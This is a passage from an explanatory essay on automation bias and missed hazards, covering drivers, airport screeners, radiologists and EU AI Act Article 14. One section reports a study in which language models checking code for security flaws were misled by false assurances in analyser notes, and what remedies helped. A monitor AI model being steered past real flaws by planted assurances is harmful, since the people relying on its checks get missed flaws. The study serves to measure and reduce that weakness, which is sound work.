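Switching the automation off for a while may restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines. During the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. Some participants then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, this group detected significantly more of its failures than participants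 whose automation had run throughout.

This is direct evidence about omissions, and the remedy doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the automation will miss. In a car, it would mean driving by hand for part of a long trip. But driving by hand on an empty road would not show the driver what his detector misses. He might become more alert but remain just as certain that the car will brake for a garbage bag.

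### Test targets

Weapons almost never appear in passengers' bags, so airports use software called threat image projection to give X-ray screeners practice at finding them. The software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether he caught it. Screeners therefore see targets more often, and the airport can measure their miss rates.

The laboratory evidence comes from *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues. They tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of searching with frequent targets and full feedback did work. People then kept to a better threshold even when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

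The threshold formula used earlier for road hazards predicts fewer misses but more false alarms when software adds images of weapons to bags. Suppose that one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the screener has a d′ of 2.4 and sets the best threshold for the rate of targets he meets. He misses 52% of the weapons and raises a false alarm on 0.7% of harmless bags. If the software adds weapons to another 20 bags in every 1,000, his misses fall to 11%, but his false alarms rise to 12%, so staff would have to open about 16 times as many harmless bags.

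The test target must also be one the detector leaves unmarked if it is to reduce errors of omission. If the software puts a box around every inserted target, a screener or radiologist practices responding to boxes and could come to rely on them even more. A hospital could instead insert old scans with known cancers that the software had missed, and tell the radiologist the result before he signs the report. Nobody can safely do the same with a pedestrian on a real road, so for drivers the method is probably limited to simulators.

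### Displays that show doubt

The prompts in Skitka's experiment failed partly because, when the automated aid gave no alert, there was nothing for them to refer to. Marking areas where detection is uncertain or has not been run would give the driver something to notice, whereas boxes mark only what has been detected.

The earlier example of 100,000 stretches of road shows how much such a mark could help. The display is empty on 97,070 of them, and 50 of those contain a hazard. Suppose that 30 of the 50 missed hazards leave a faint trace, such as a score just below the reporting threshold, and that the display shows a question mark for each. Suppose it also shows a question mark on 2% of the 97,020 clear stretches where it was empty, or about 1,940. The chance of a hazard when the display is completely blank then falls from 1 in 1,940 to about 1 in 4,750, and the chance when it shows a question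 mark is 1 in 66.

The blank display is now more trustworthy, and the question mark shows the driver where to look. But the driver will see about 65 false question marks for every real hazard. The ratio would be far worse on an ordinary road, where hazards are much rarer than 1 in 100. A driver could learn to ignore the question marks, much as the drone pilots stopped responding to some of their alerts. The detector picks up no trace of the other 20 hazards, so displaying its uncertainty cannot reveal them.

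Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, tested a simpler way to display the car's uncertainty on 215 people in a driving simulator. The car drove at Level 3 automation, so they could watch videos on a head-up display in their forward view. For one group, bars beside the video grew and turned from green to red as the car's uncertainty about the situation increased. For another, the message "check environment" replaced the picture but not the sound when uncertainty was high. A third group had both, and a fourth had only the video.

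The interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road, and they alternated more when the bars had warned them first. The bars alone made monitoring worse than having no uncertainty display. A coloured bar next to a video may be one more thing to look at, or it may reassure people whenever it is green.

This experiment measured where people looked, which doesn't establish whether they would catch a hazard the system missed. Nearly all the test-track drivers who crashed were looking at the road just before they hit the obstacle. The interruptions also depended on the car detecting its own uncertainty, so the film would keep playing if a detector classified a trailer as open sky with high confidence.

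Trust is an even poorer measure of these displays. Gerber and colleagues describe one uncertainty display, a face making hand gestures, that raised drivers' trust in the automation, and another, with seven bars, that lowered it. Its designers argued that lower trust was an improvement because it better matched the car's abilities. Neither result shows whether drivers missed fewer hazards.

Lights that draw the driver's attention outside the car have done somewhat better. In the simulator study *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016), one design combined such lights with seat vibrations to prompt a response. It improved hazard detection in some scenarios compared with a design that gave only warning sounds, but it did not help drivers intervene, possibly because the combination was annoying. A display behind the steering wheel that showed the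 automation's status didn't help them intervene either.

A light can point to a particular hazard only if something has located it, so this remedy works best for hazards that the car has detected and the driver has not. If the car has missed a hazard, a light can at most prompt the driver to look back at the road as a whole.

Marking the limits of the detector's coverage would cause fewer false alarms, because the limits change slowly. van den Beukel and colleagues cite research in which drivers who knew their system's technical limits cut back on other activities when conditions made it less reliable. They also cite a warning that continuously displaying a system's capabilities could clutter the screen and confuse and distract drivers. Drivers might also stop noticing a grey zone that never changes. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare how many drivers miss an unmarked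 hazard in two groups using the same display, one with coverage marks and one without.

### Judging before seeing the output

If a radiologist reads a scan and records his findings before the software shows its marks, he cannot cut that search short because an area is unmarked. In principle, requiring this order could recover most of the unmarked cancers that Taib's readers found without the software but missed with it.

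A radiologist may still drop a correct suspicion of cancer if he can quietly delete his first opinion after seeing a clean result from the software. The rule would have to keep the first opinion on record and require a reason for dropping it. It would also have to cover scans that the software leaves unmarked, which the chest X-ray rule described by Karraz and Shahin did not.

Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation has reduced overreliance in experiments on AI advice. But those experiments mainly tested wrong advice, so they are only indirect evidence about cases where the AI gives no alert. A radiologist who knows that software will check the scan next may also search less carefully the first time. The biggest drawback is the time this takes. Hospitals buy the software partly to reduce radiologists' workload, and a full unaided reading of every scan would undo much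 of that reduction.

Drivers can't use this remedy in the same form. The road and the display change continuously, so a driver can never finish his own search before the display shows what the car has detected.

### A second machine as the checker

An organisation might try to avoid human inattention by having another program check the detector. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested a version of this with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The models checked short pieces of code for security flaws, with notes from an analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. The models also had the code itself, which showed that the check was missing.

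The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true, and 64% when the notes about the same operations contained false assurances. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points, while some others lost little or nothing. False alarms, which said that a check was missing when it was there, did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. The models tended to look for the check and find it.

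In its ordinary answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each statement separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually find the errors in false assurances, but often didn't look for them unless asked. People using automated aids often fail in the same way, though the causes may differ.

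The 11-point loss is the difference in deepseek-chat's detection of flawed code between false and true notes, so some of it may come from losing the help of true notes rather than from the assurances themselves. True notes seemed to raise detection by about six points over no notes, though that gain could be due to chance.

Liu and Gao then tried to make the models more careful. The table shows how often the models found flawed code despite false assurances.

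| Remedy | Model and test | Without the remedy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, first set | 64% | 82% |
| Present assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, new code | 38% | 45% |
| Check each claim separately and show which are false | deepseek-chat, final test | 54% | 66% |
| Check each claim separately and show which are false | qwen-plus, final test | 78% | 84% |

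Presenting the assurances as claims to verify seemed very effective on the first set of code, but when the researchers repeated it on new code, the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. They had chosen this remedy because it did best of four on the first set, and choosing that way tends to favour a lucky result. The separate check was more dependable for deepseek-chat, because the researchers had fixed the method and the prediction before running the final test, but the improvement for qwen-plus could be due to chance. Having deepseek-chat judge the code before seeing the notes added only about five points against false assurances.

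These were explicit statements that the code was safe, whereas a detector that misses a hazard usually gives no warning at all. In a variation closer to that situation, the researchers deleted the assurances from the notes. deepseek-chat found no more of the flaws that the false assurances had concealed, so removing the assurances was apparently not enough to make it search for them.

The separate check also needs a statement to test, much as Skitka's prompt could appear only beside an instruction. When a detector reports nothing, there is no statement to test, so the checking program would have to work from a list of everything the detector should have examined, or examine the scene again itself, as the second model did with the descriptions of scans. A second machine can therefore miss what the first one missed, and is most likely to help when it searches its own evidence from the beginning.

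### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

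The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has moved them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety rules already cover. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply Article 14 directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules, but the European Commission has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new approval rules.

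The article requires awareness of automation bias but sets no method for measuring it and no limit on missed hazards. Skitka's lesson made students aware of the bias without measurably reducing their omissions. A company could meet the requirement with similar training and would not have to test whether its users then missed fewer problems. The article also does not define whether a system's silence counts as output. Its requirement to understand a system's limitations could justify coverage marks or training with real failures, but the article specifies neither.

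It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most uses, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This guards against acting on a false match, but if the system fails to recognise the person it is looking for, there is no match to confirm.
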